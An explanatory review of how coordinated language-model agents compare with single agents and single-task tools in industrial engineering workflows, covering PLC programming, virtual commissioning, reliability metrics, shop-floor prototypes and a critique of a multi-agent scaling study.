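# Coordinating several AI agents across industrial engineering workflows, compared with automating single tasks

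## From single-task tools to coordinated agents

Industrial engineering turns a requirement into a working machine or plant. Engineers write down what the plant must do, program its controllers, test the program against a simulation, put the real equipment into service and keep it running. Software has long helped with each stage through single-task automation, in which each tool does one job and people or fixed software pass its output to the next. For example, a compiler checks code, a simulator runs a model, and an AI model flags an odd vibration.

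Companies are now trying agents, which can carry a job through many steps instead of automating a single task. An agent is a system built on a language model that chooses actions, uses tools and reacts to the results in pursuit of a goal. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents share the job and exchange messages or intermediate results. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, decides which agent does what and when to stop. Much of the delay in engineering, and many of the mistakes, arise at handoffs, where a result and its context pass from one stage to the next. Coordinated agents could reduce these problems, but they could also remove the chance for people to catch mistakes at handoffs.

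### A gripper, a lift and a timer

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs programmable logic controller (PLC) programs against a simulated plant, illustrates a fault in programs that language models write. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors, computes commands and sends them to machinery many times a second. In the paper's example, it controls a gripper that picks up a workpiece and a lift that raises it. The program signals the gripper to close, waits a fixed time, then signals the lift to rise. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper needs longer than the wait, the lift rises without the workpiece.

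In a hypothetical case, the gripper can take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds to close, and the program waits 0.5 seconds.

The requirements document needs much more detail than "pick up the part and raise it". In the format that Kim and colleagues use, it gives the goal and the deadline, every signal and its meaning, the starting state, how each device responds to a command, the permitted range of conditions, any required order of events, and the forbidden actions. For this cell, the range of closing times and the meaning of the sensor signal both matter. "Gripper closed" could mean that the jaws have reached the end of their travel or that they are holding something. A careful programmer would make the lift wait for a signal that the gripper holds the part. The faulty program uses a timer instead, and it still compiles without errors.

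Engineers then test the program on a virtual model of the cell, a step they call virtual commissioning. This model is offline, unlike a digital twin, which stays in step with the real machine. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this step is laborious because the control program and the moving 3D model are in separate tools that store data in incompatible forms, so an engineer has to match each program variable to its simulated sensor or actuator by hand. The faulty program passes if the simulated gripper closes in 0.4 seconds, and fails only if somebody tests a slow gripper. Kim and colleagues therefore run their programs under varied conditions, 473 across 100 tasks.

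During commissioning proper, engineers run the program on the real controller and encounter effects that the model left out. For instance, Kim and colleagues' simulator covers response times but not contact forces, so it would not show a part slipping out of the gripper's jaws. The engineers watch a new, fast gripper pick up a few dozen parts, see nothing wrong and hand over the cell.

A year later the gripper's seals have worn, and it now takes 0.6 seconds to close. That is still within the permitted range, but the lift starts leaving parts behind. A maintenance technician will probably blame the gripper, and a diagnostic model might also identify it as the cause, but the mistake is in the program, three stages earlier in the workflow.

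### Three ways to run the process

The first way is to give each stage its own tool and have an engineer transfer the results from one stage to the next. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on engineering analysis in aerospace, describes designers who move repeatedly between tools and scripts and adapt the workflow as requirements, models and interfaces change. This is slow, but it includes unplanned checks. For example, the engineer who connects the program to the simulation has to look up what "gripper closed" means, and may well notice that the program never reads the signal.

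The second way is to have one agent do every stage, in one loop with one memory. Because there are no handoffs, no information is lost between stages. But the agent can also carry a misreading from one stage to the next. If it took "gripper closed" to mean "part held" when it wrote the program, it is likely to test the program on the same assumption.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that comes close to this arrangement for the middle of the chain. It gives advice, writes code, sends the code to a compiler and loads it onto the PLC. The engineer controls each step by requesting the code, triggering the compiler and confirming deployment. Kersting and Benndorf have shown the assistant on one demonstration plant, a machine that sorts metal discs by colour, but have yet to evaluate it quantitatively. Besides giving the model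 the list of signals and labels, they had to explain where the disc magazines stand and which way the belt runs, which an engineer beside the plant would see. *SemaPLC* (2026), an agent system for PLC code in settings such as the robot maker KUKA, instead uses a program to decide whether to accept each result.

The third way is to divide the work among several coordinated agents. One might interpret the requirements, a second write the program while a third builds the simulation, and a fourth review the result. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) sketches such a division across engineering disciplines. In this scheme, specialised software still does the calculations, while engineers set the objectives, judge the results and remain responsible for the design. Diekmann and colleagues have built a smaller hierarchy of agents and tested it on a laboratory production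 line. Its functions include suggesting ranked matches between program variables and simulated parts.

| | Single-task tools, engineers between them | One agent for every stage | Several coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the context | The engineers, in their heads and their documents | The agent, in one memory | Each agent holds a part; the rest depends on what the handoffs carry |
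| Who checks each handoff | The engineer who carries the result across | The agent itself, unless the designer adds a check | Another agent or a program, if the designer adds a check |
| What can run in parallel | Whatever different engineers can work on at once | Little, since one loop takes the steps in turn | Stages that do not need each other's results |
| Who signs off | An engineer at each stage | Whoever the company appoints, perhaps only at the end | Whoever the company appoints, perhaps only at the end |

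Five stages have four handoffs, and in the first arrangement a person checks the work at each one (second row). The other two arrangements can keep those checks, as Kersting and Benndorf's design does, but much of the promised time saving comes from dropping them.

Most published comparisons set several agents against one agent on the same long task, the third arrangement against the second. These experiments can show whether dividing the work helps, but not what a company gains or loses by taking engineers out of the handoffs, because neither side includes engineers. Kim and colleagues compared four workflows that generate and then verify PLC code, one of them with several agents, against the same model writing each program in a single attempt. The workflows did not consistently improve results in the simulated plant. This experiment also did not compare them with an engineer using a compiler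 and a simulator.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development*, provide one of the few comparisons between coordinated agents and a single-task tool. Developers at Volvo Group were writing the software interfaces through which mobile apps read and adjust a vehicle's settings. They had an AI coding assistant, but still had to reconcile specifications, signal definitions and mapping documents by hand, and a single ambiguous signal could delay the work for days. Wang and colleagues replaced this manual work with three coordinated services built on language models: one writes the code that reads and sets vehicle signals, one matches signals to the properties that the apps need, and one assembles the interface. Development time per interface fell from about five hours to under seven minutes, with an F1 score (which penalises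 both wrong and missing items) of 93.7%.

That is a large saving, and the baseline suits the question. But the result comes from vehicle software, where errors don't move a lift at the wrong time, and the services work more like a pipeline than a team of agents that choose their own next steps. The automatic tests that accept each piece of code are also based on the same documents as the code, so a misleading document may make both wrong.

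### From bidding by rule to language models

Software agents in industry are much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out what became the classic way for them to share work. A node with a task to assign, called the manager, announces a brief description of the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain, and a deadline. Idle nodes that qualify can bid, and the manager awards the contract to the most suitable. In Smith's example of a network that maps vehicle traffic, a processor announces that it needs signal data from sensors in its area. A sensor node replies with its position and a list of its three sensors, and the processor awards it a contract for two of them. Both nodes choose, with the sensor node favouring the nearest processor and the processor favouring a good spread of sensors. A contractor can also split up its task and announce the pieces,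 becoming a manager itself.

Shaw and Whinston (1987) applied the scheme to manufacturing in *A Distributed Knowledge-Based Approach to Flexible Automation*, and by 2000 a related scheme was running beside a cylinder-head line at a DaimlerChrysler plant in Stuttgart. In that system, described in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000), each workpiece auctions its next operations. A machine that can do the first of them replies with the state of its buffer and the sequence of operations it could perform, and the workpiece gives priority to the machine with the emptiest buffer. The buffer count includes parts the machine has finished that are still waiting for a next machine. A blockage therefore makes one machine stop taking work, then the machine before it, and so on back to the loader, which feeds in fewer parts.

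In a simulation with 36 machines, this system handled 70.54 workpieces an hour, against a theoretical optimum of 70.73. The simulation did not compare it with human dispatchers or a single central controller. Bussmann and Schild also proved that the system cannot deadlock, meaning that no ring of machines can end up waiting for one another forever. Their proof relies on every agent following a fixed rule, which a language model does not do when it generates its next message.

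Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* that structured conversation, assigned roles and written prompts replaced explicit protocols when language models arrived. Only three of the 88 publications they reviewed, most of them about prototypes, showed agents negotiating, compared with about 42% in an earlier survey of conventional systems. Agents are also used less for planning and scheduling and more for assisting users, while fault diagnosis is roughly as common as before.

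Because the literature often uses "agent" for anything with a language model in it, Henkel and colleagues also propose a working definition. They define the new kind of industrial agent as a self-contained piece of hardware or software within an industrial system that can act autonomously to meet the objectives its designers specified. Its central component is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, which it uses to interpret context, make decisions, and choose and carry out actions. A chatbot that drafts a gripper program on request does not qualify because it only produces text. The bidding machines in Stuttgart acted on their own but had no foundation model. An agent that writes the program, runs the simulation, and uses any failure to revise the code meets the full definition.

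### Reliability and average accuracy

Two systems could each write a correct control program 90% of the time but fail in different ways. The first always fails on the same tenth of jobs, such as those with two grippers, and never on the rest. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any job. Their average accuracy is the same, but an engineer would much prefer the first because a human programmer could handle the two-gripper jobs.

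Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as separate from accuracy for this sort of reason. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (limits on how bad a failure gets). They measure consistency of outcome by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate on that task, and averaging over the tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.64, while a system that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.

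*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a more widely used measure called Pass^k. It is the chance that a system succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. For the second system and eight independent attempts, it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The system's probability of failure on demand, the chance of a wrong result on a single request, is only 10%, yet it has about a 57% chance of failing at least once in eight attempts. Pass@k is instead the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which here is practically 100%. That measure suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but not a production cell, which can't choose the best of eight attempts.

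The first system has a Pass^8 of 90% because it succeeds on all eight attempts at any task it can do once. Raising the overall average to the eighth power would give 43% for both systems, so *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) computes the measure for each task before averaging. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that if the attempts share some hidden condition, Pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the kth power, and that a large gap between the two suggests the attempts are not independent.

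A model's success rate on single attempts can be much higher than its Pass^8, the rate at which it completes the same task correctly eight times in a row. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests models on auditing rather than engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds in 69% of single attempts and has a Pass^8 of 44%. If every task had a 69% chance of success and the attempts were independent, Pass^8 would be about 5%. GPT-6 Astra falls from 44% to 13%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash falls only from 28% to 18%. GPT-6 Astra is therefore clearly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on average, but a worse choice for someone who needs the same job done correctly eight times in a row.

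Pass^k takes many runs to measure. Given n attempts at a task and c successes, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. Nine successes in ten attempts give a Pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%, while ten successes would give 100%. These errors average out over many tasks, but an estimate from ten runs of one job is unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. This is easier to meet in software than in a factory, where somebody has to put the workpiece back after a failed lift.

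Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. The tests covered only single agents and included no industrial work. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. They argue that the importance of this depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect, acting as a "reliability backstop". An agent that is right nine times in ten may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. In the production cell, the engineer who moves the program into the simulator is that backstop. Without one, a tenth of the second system's programs reach the controller with a fault unless another check stops them.

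## How work is divided and routed between agents

An orchestrator, which can be a language model or ordinary code, splits the goal into parts, assigns them to agents, passes on the context they need, collects their results and decides whether to stop. Information can be lost at each step.

The orchestrator splits the requirements into a list of tasks. For the gripper cell, these might be to write the control program, build the simulation, test the program against the simulation and review the results. Facts that several tasks need are the most likely to get lost. For example, the program, the simulation and the test all depend on the gripper's closing time of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. If the orchestrator lists it only under "simulation", the agent that writes the program doesn't receive it.

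To match tasks with agents, the orchestrator needs a description of what each agent can do. Nodes in the Contract Net decided for themselves whether to bid on a task, but agents built on language models seldom negotiate, so the orchestrator usually has to rely on the descriptions alone. If an agent is described as testing PLC programs but its only tool is a compiler, any test assigned to it will only check whether the code compiles.

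Next, the orchestrator writes a message or file for each agent based on the information it has. Unlike a single agent, a team has to compress what it has learned into these messages. The agent that read the requirements may have worked out what "gripper closed" means in this cell. If its summary lists only "available signal: gripper closed", the next agent has to guess the meaning.

Collecting combines several agents' results into one. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of forecasting agents, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) list averaging, voting and selection by an orchestrator among the possible methods. Averaging suits forecasts because independent errors partly cancel, but two PLC programs cannot be averaged. An orchestrator that merges results can hide a disagreement between them, for example when the PLC program allows 0.5 seconds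 for the gripper to close and the simulation assumes 0.4.

Finally, the orchestrator checks the combined result against a stopping rule, then finishes, starts another round or calls an engineer. Common rules are a maximum number of rounds, agreement among the agents, and a limit on time or cost. None of these depends on whether the lift works. A rule that requires passing a test is better, provided the test includes a slow gripper.

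### A formal description

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) represents an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, a₁ to aₙ. E is the environment they share, which for the gripper cell includes the documents, the compiler, the simulator and eventually the machinery. C lists which agents can send messages to which. Ω is the orchestration policy, which sets how to combine results, whether the orchestrator can overrule an agent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. With n = 1, this describes a single-agent system.

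Each agent has a language model, a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a decision function π that picks the next action from the agent's history h. One step looks like this:

αₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(αₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

Each agent keeps a history that begins with the task description and records each action the agent takes and the observation the environment returns. The system truncates this history when it exceeds the model's context limit. Each agent decides what to do from its own history, so it can use what another agent has learned only if it receives that information in a message or looks it up again.

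Beyond these four symbols, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ask the engineer building such a system to specify the format of each agent's input and output, which agent has authority over each kind of decision, when each agent takes its turn, and how failures are handled. Formats need particular care because a language model usually, but not always, follows the one it is given. Ordinary software has to check the output and, if necessary, prompt the model again.

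### Four ways to connect a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues compare a single agent with four multi-agent layouts. In the table, k is the maximum number of steps per agent, n the number of agents, r the number of orchestrator rounds, d the number of discussion rounds and p the number of rounds of direct messages between agents. The formulas describe how the counts grow and are not exact totals. The last column gives the extra turns each layout needed in their experiments, relative to one agent.

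| Layout | Who exchanges messages | Model calls | Messages | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | k | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | Each agent with a collector | nk + 1 | 1, for the final collection | 58% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | dnk + 1 | dn | 263% |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each agent | rnk + r | rn | 285% |
| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus some agents directly | rnk + r + p | rn, plus the direct messages | 515% |

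With three agents, ten steps each and two rounds, the independent layout uses about 31 model calls and each of the others uses just over 60, compared with 10 for a single agent.

In an independent layout for the gripper cell, three agents would each write a complete program without seeing the others' work. The collector in these experiments joins the outputs without comparing them, so an engineer would receive three programs for one PLC, possibly all with the same timer. This layout is better suited to searching three sets of manuals than to stages that need each other's results.

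In a centralized team, one orchestrator would send the requirements to a programming agent and a simulation agent, then send both results to a reviewer. The orchestrator is well placed to notice that the two agents have assumed different closing times. But if the programming agent needs to know what a signal means, it has to ask through the orchestrator, which may shorten or misread the question.

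In a decentralized team, the programming agent could ask the simulation agent directly, and all the agents would discuss the design until they agreed. They might well agree on the half-second timer, since no agent has the job of overruling the others. The hybrid layout keeps the orchestrator in charge and adds a direct link between the programming and simulation agents. In theory it suits this cell best, but it needs the most turns. In practice the best choice varies with the task, and the team scores ranged from 81% above the single agent's to 70% below.

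### Who chooses the next step

A layout determines which agents can exchange messages, but someone or something still has to choose the order of work. That includes deciding what to do next when, for example, the simulation agent unexpectedly reports that the simulated gripper has no sensor for detecting a part.

When a developer fixes the route in advance, the system can respond to a case only if the developer wrote a branch for it. Otherwise, it halts or passes the report to a stage that can't use it. A result in the right format with the wrong content is more dangerous because it goes straight to the next stage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe how later stages in a fixed pipeline then build on the first stage's mistake. But a fixed route also makes the system easier to debug, because the stages run in the same order every time.

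Alternatively, a model can plan the work as a graph, with tasks as points and arrows from each task to those that need its result. For the gripper cell, the program and the simulation would both depend on the requirements and could proceed in parallel. The test would need both, and the review would follow the test. Ordinary software can run this graph by starting each task once its inputs are ready. When the sensor turns out to be missing, the test has to wait, but the programming agent carries on and may be writing code that relies on the sensor. The planner then has to revise the graph. A system that cannot do this is following a fixed route, even though a model planned it.

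A supervisor picks the next agent after seeing each result, instead of planning the whole route in advance. If a sensor is missing, it could send the task back to the agent that read the requirements, or ask an engineer. This requires another decision after every result, and if the supervisor is a language model, the route can differ between runs. The supervisor can also keep sending work to the same agents without making progress.

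All three methods need a policy for an agent that fails outright. The system can retry with a corrected prompt, use a default, continue without the agent, or abort. Some of these options are much safer for forecasts than for machinery. Leaving one forecaster out of an average does little harm, but when a part sensor is missing, the obvious default is a timer, which is the original fault.

### Dividing the work by engineering discipline

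*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) copies the structure of an engineering department. A "Chief Engineer" agent interprets the request, plans the work and assigns it to agents for aerodynamics, acoustics, structures and optimisation. Established simulation programs do the calculations. The Chief Engineer gives each agent only the context it considers relevant and tells it which files to read. The structural agent, for instance, reads the aerodynamic loads from a file that the aerodynamics agent wrote, which keeps the numbers intact and leaves a record.

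The single test job was to design a light, quiet aluminium wing for a small drone. The Chief Engineer selected four standard airfoils (wing cross-sections) and specified 12 airflow simulations. From the results, the acoustic agent estimated the noise and the system chose an airfoil. The structural agent then simulated 432 versions of the wing's internal structure. The optimisation agent fitted a statistical model to those results and proposed a design whose predicted stress was 18% lower than that of the best simulated version. The whole process took two to three hours.

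A model plans the simulations, but the published procedure routes the work through six phases in a fixed order. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some adaptability for reproducibility. When a simulation fails, the system identifies the type of error, applies a matching correction, such as a change to the mesh (the grid on which the simulator calculates), and tries up to three times from a saved state. None of the 432 structural simulations needed a person to step in.

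That success rate measures whether the simulations ran, and the engineering choices behind them look weaker. The 12 airflow simulations set the four airfoils at different angles to the air, from 1° to 6° at the highest speed, so they do not compare the airfoils under the same conditions. The estimated noise at each speed was also identical to a tenth of a decibel for all four airfoils. Xu and colleagues treat this as a finding. It might be a real effect, or the noise calculation might not have used the airfoil's shape properly. In their validation, the noise model was off by 4.2 to 6.3 decibels, more than the 3.1-decibel difference between the slowest and fastest cases. An acoustics engineer would probably have queried the result before anyone ran 432 simulations on the chosen airfoil. The study shows that this division of work can run from end to end, but not that it is better, because it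 does not compare the system with a single agent or a team of engineers.

### Connecting agents to machines

The drone wing existed only in software, but agents that operate a plant also need a way to call machine functions, exchange messages and check the state of the equipment. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic et al., 2026) combines three existing standards for this.

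An agent can close a gripper through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. MCP presents the action as a tool with a name, a description and a list of inputs. When the agent calls the tool, an MCP server translates the call into OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment. Under OPC UA, a machine offers its data as typed variables and its functions as methods that other software can call. Engineers call such a function a skill. Only the MCP server needs the machine's address and the details of the method, so a company that replaces the gripper can update the server without changing the agent.

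Messages travel separately over MQTT. A sender publishes each message under a topic, and a central program called a broker delivers it to every subscriber to that topic. Agents therefore don't need each other's addresses, and a new one can join without changes to the others.

Agents can get the plant's state from a digital twin. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a University of Stuttgart dissertation, Xia (2026) uses the twin both to describe the equipment to the agents and to carry out their commands. Raw signals would mean little to a language model, so a program translates them into sentences using rules that engineers write in advance. A PLC bit changing from 0 to 1 can mean "motor on" for the device, "workpiece transport begins" for the controller above it, and "logistics task starts" for production planning. Each agent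 subscribes to the events relevant to its role.

Even with these connections, a result can be ambiguous. For example, an OPC UA method that closes the gripper could return "success" whether or not the jaws hold a part.

### Two prototypes on the shop floor

Köhle and colleagues tested their system on a simulation of a real demonstration line, in which a six-sided conveyor connects six modules that place wooden blocks on plates, inspect them, remove bad blocks and deliver the product. They compared three designs. In the first, the conveyor's agent orchestrated six module agents. In the second, the module agents messaged one another directly. In the third, a single agent controlled everything. All three used the same small open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, and received an up-to-date description of the plant before every decision. A separate program hid any tool that was physically impossible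 to use at that moment.

Each design attempted nine challenges ten times, for 270 runs in all. The table shows the number of successful runs out of ten.

| Challenge | Orchestrator | Direct messages | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five routine orders, including a refill and a rework | 10 on each | 10 on each | 10 on each |
| Two orders at once | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| One assembly module holds only defective blocks | 2 | 9 | 10 |
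| An assembly module reports success but places nothing | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| A conveyor segment reports success but the plate stays put | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Average over all nine | 87% | 93% | 93% |

A conventional program that relies on the success message would carry on despite either of the last two faults. The agents had no specific instructions for these faults and had to infer them from the mismatch between the success message and the state of the plant. The orchestrator always found a way around the blocked conveyor. But with the defective blocks, it usually kept sending the plate back and forth between the same assembly module and the inspection module until time ran out, after an average of 17 minutes.

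Köhle and colleagues offer two explanations for the orchestrator's success with the conveyor. The more convincing one is that the orchestrator handled only routing and coordination, while the single agent also had to manage assembly, inspection and delivery. The other is that the orchestrator had an overall view of the transport network, but this can't be the full explanation because the single agent had the same view and solved the problem only four times.

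Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate, since a design that truly succeeds 74% of the time would still score ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The gap between two and ten successes is too large to be luck, but the gap between the averages of 87% and 93% depends entirely on which faults the researchers chose to include. The experiment compares several agents with one agent, but not with conventional control software or human operators.

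Xia used a real modular production system in a Stuttgart laboratory. The dissertation dates from 2026, but its experiments are older. In the first version, published in 2023, a manager agent reads the twin's description of each module's skills and turns a request into a sequence of those skills. Operator agents then break each skill down into basic machine functions. In one example, a customer returns a wooden nameplate and asks for a logo on the back. The manager agent plans to fetch it from storage, take it to the painting module, print the logo, inspect it and return it to storage, with a transport robot moving it between modules.

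Of 50 plans generated with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, 96% could run without error, 88% would make the right product, and only 6% used the minimum number of steps. The original paper describes these as 50 outputs for one example, while the dissertation's summary describes 50 different tasks. The difference matters because 50 attempts at one task measure consistency and give little evidence of how the system would handle other requests.

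That version planned everything in advance and had no memory of how its actions had changed the plant. In a second version, published in 2025, an agent reads the recent log after each change and issues a command. Xia tested the choice of commands on 100 recorded situations and counted an answer as correct if it matched a reference command. GPT-4o got 81% right overall, including every routine case but only 41% of exceptions such as missing parts and sensor failures. The percentages imply that it handled about 13 of 32 exceptions correctly. In one test case, a conveyor failed to move forward and a model tried to reverse it to clear a possible jam, when the correct response was to alert the supervisor.

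After further training on pairs of events and commands from the same production system, GPT-4o scored 100%, including on exceptions. Xia warns that such training is suitable only when engineers know the range of situations the system will face. Exceptions are often situations that nobody listed. The test scored one command at a time, so it doesn't show how often a whole production run would succeed. It compared models with each other, before and after training, but not with conventional automation.

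### What stays with the PLC

In both prototypes, the agents choose skills and conventional software carries them out, partly because agents are too slow to control the equipment directly. *PLCBench* (2026) explains that in a PLC's rapid cycle, the equipment's response to one set of commands provides the input for the next. In Köhle and colleagues' simplest challenge, the orchestrator's team took 71 seconds to make 18 tool calls, or about four seconds per call, including any time the simulator took. The gripper closes in at most 0.8 seconds. A lift that waited for an agent's approval would stand idle for several seconds on every part, and an agent that had to stop a dangerous movement would act far too late.

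*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the process determines how quickly a decision must be made. Slow supervisory decisions with tens of seconds to spare can go to a model in the cloud, despite the network delay. For a process that needs tight, continuous regulation, designers can split the control between a language model that supervises and a conventional controller that handles the fast part.

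Language models are also unpredictable, and making them faster would not change that. The same prompt can produce different commands. Engineers can reduce this variation through the model's settings, but the model can still produce the same wrong command each time. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives the example of RT-2, which controls a robot directly and responds in under a second, but with essentially no formal guarantees. The survey therefore assigns language models to slow supervision and leaves stability to a certified controller, which keeps variables such as temperature or position within bounds regardless of the model's output.

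In the gripper cell, the PLC would still read the sensors, time the movements and wait for the signal that a part is gripped before lifting it. An agent could decide which part to pick next, or respond when the gripper fails three times in a row. For simple, repetitive work, Xia considers conventional PLC control more efficient and more reliable than a language model. Köhle and colleagues suggest using agents before production starts instead. The agents would work out and test a sequence in simulation, and an engineer would review the finished program before it runs on the real machines.

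## When several agents do better or worse than one

In Köhle and colleagues' simulated plant, a single agent did as well as the better of two teams, but the study covered only one plant and one small model. Kim, Gu and colleagues made the same comparison across 260 configurations, each combining a language model, a layout and a benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The layouts were a single agent and the four kinds of team described above, mostly with three workers.

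None of the six benchmarks is industrial, and as in most such comparisons, no configuration has engineers passing work between single-task tools.

### Results by type of task

Every layout had the same tools and task instructions. The table shows the share of tasks that one agent completed, averaged over the models, and the relative change in that share with the best and worst teams.

| Task and benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
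|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
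| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The 81% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. Averaged over all benchmarks and team layouts, the change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%, so the average doesn't predict the result for any particular task.

Kim, Gu and colleagues examined records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. In the financial tasks, one worker looked at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, none needing the others' results. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same kinds of sources one after another and covered too few of them.

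To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite in a grid, and crafts the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another, and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The other two used part of the team's budget on messages.

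Financial analysis and Minecraft crafting differ in whether one step has to wait for another. The paper gives them nearly the same complexity score, 0.407 and 0.419 respectively, so the score doesn't support the idea that teams suit complicated tasks. The score also couldn't explain the teams' results, because it is partly based on how badly they did on each benchmark.

### The cost of coordination

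A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average, while an independent team needed 11.4 (58% more) and a hybrid team needed 44.3 (515% more). Conversation between agents accounts for only part of this overhead, because workers in the independent team exchanged no messages and still needed more turns than a single agent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents:

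T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 157 turns when extended to ten agents. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents. Their tests with up to nine agents fit this conclusion only loosely, since teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents.

The budget may not have been fixed across systems. The paper states that all systems had matched totals of steps and reasoning tokens (the units of text a model generates while it works). Yet its settings allow a single agent ten steps and a centralized team 45, from three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds. The two had nearly equal success rates, but the centralized team had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial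 analysis could therefore come from extra computation, and a single agent with 45 steps might have closed part of the gap.

Tools are another proposed cause. WorkBench gives agents 16 tools, and an agent with a small share of the budget is less able to work out which to use. The statistical support is weak. The effect is significant when the analysis treats all 260 results as independent (p = 0.002), but not when it accounts for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.205).

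### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On software repair, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% in a centralized or decentralized team. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 30% to 55% in the four teams. If the best of the four teams is used each time, the rule fits 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, which matches the paper's reported 94%. This test slightly favors the rule, because the best of four noisy scores will often beat a low single-agent score by luck.

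The number 45% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. In it, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which converts to a success rate of about 45%.

This is a weak basis for a design rule. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone would move the threshold from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for grouping by benchmark (p = 0.105). Kim, Gu and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, but only a different term passes their strictest check, the one relating the single agent's success rate to success in general. That term mostly means that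 tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

A threshold of some kind is still plausible. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing agent systems at equal cost, works through a simple model of discussion. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents are right, the expected change is

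(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only when p is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.18 and b = 0.22, the threshold happens to be 45%. If agents abandoned right answers only 6% of the time, it would be 75%. So discussion can hurt a group that is usually right, simply because it has more right answers to lose, but the point at which this happens depends on the task and the agents. There is no reason to expect 45% everywhere.

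A low success rate for single agents is also not enough to make a team worthwhile. Single agents did about as badly on web research and command-line work as on financial analysis, but the best teams gained only 9% on web research and 2% on command-line work.

### How far the results reach

Four of the benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks each, but the two coding benchmarks used only 20, so a typical coding score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

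On configurations not used to fit it, the full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success. A version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measurements of overhead, messages and errors add very little to the prediction. The formula is better at ranking layouts on familiar benchmarks, where it identifies the best one 87% of the time. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues applied it to web research with three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid layout would be best for all three, and was wrong each time.

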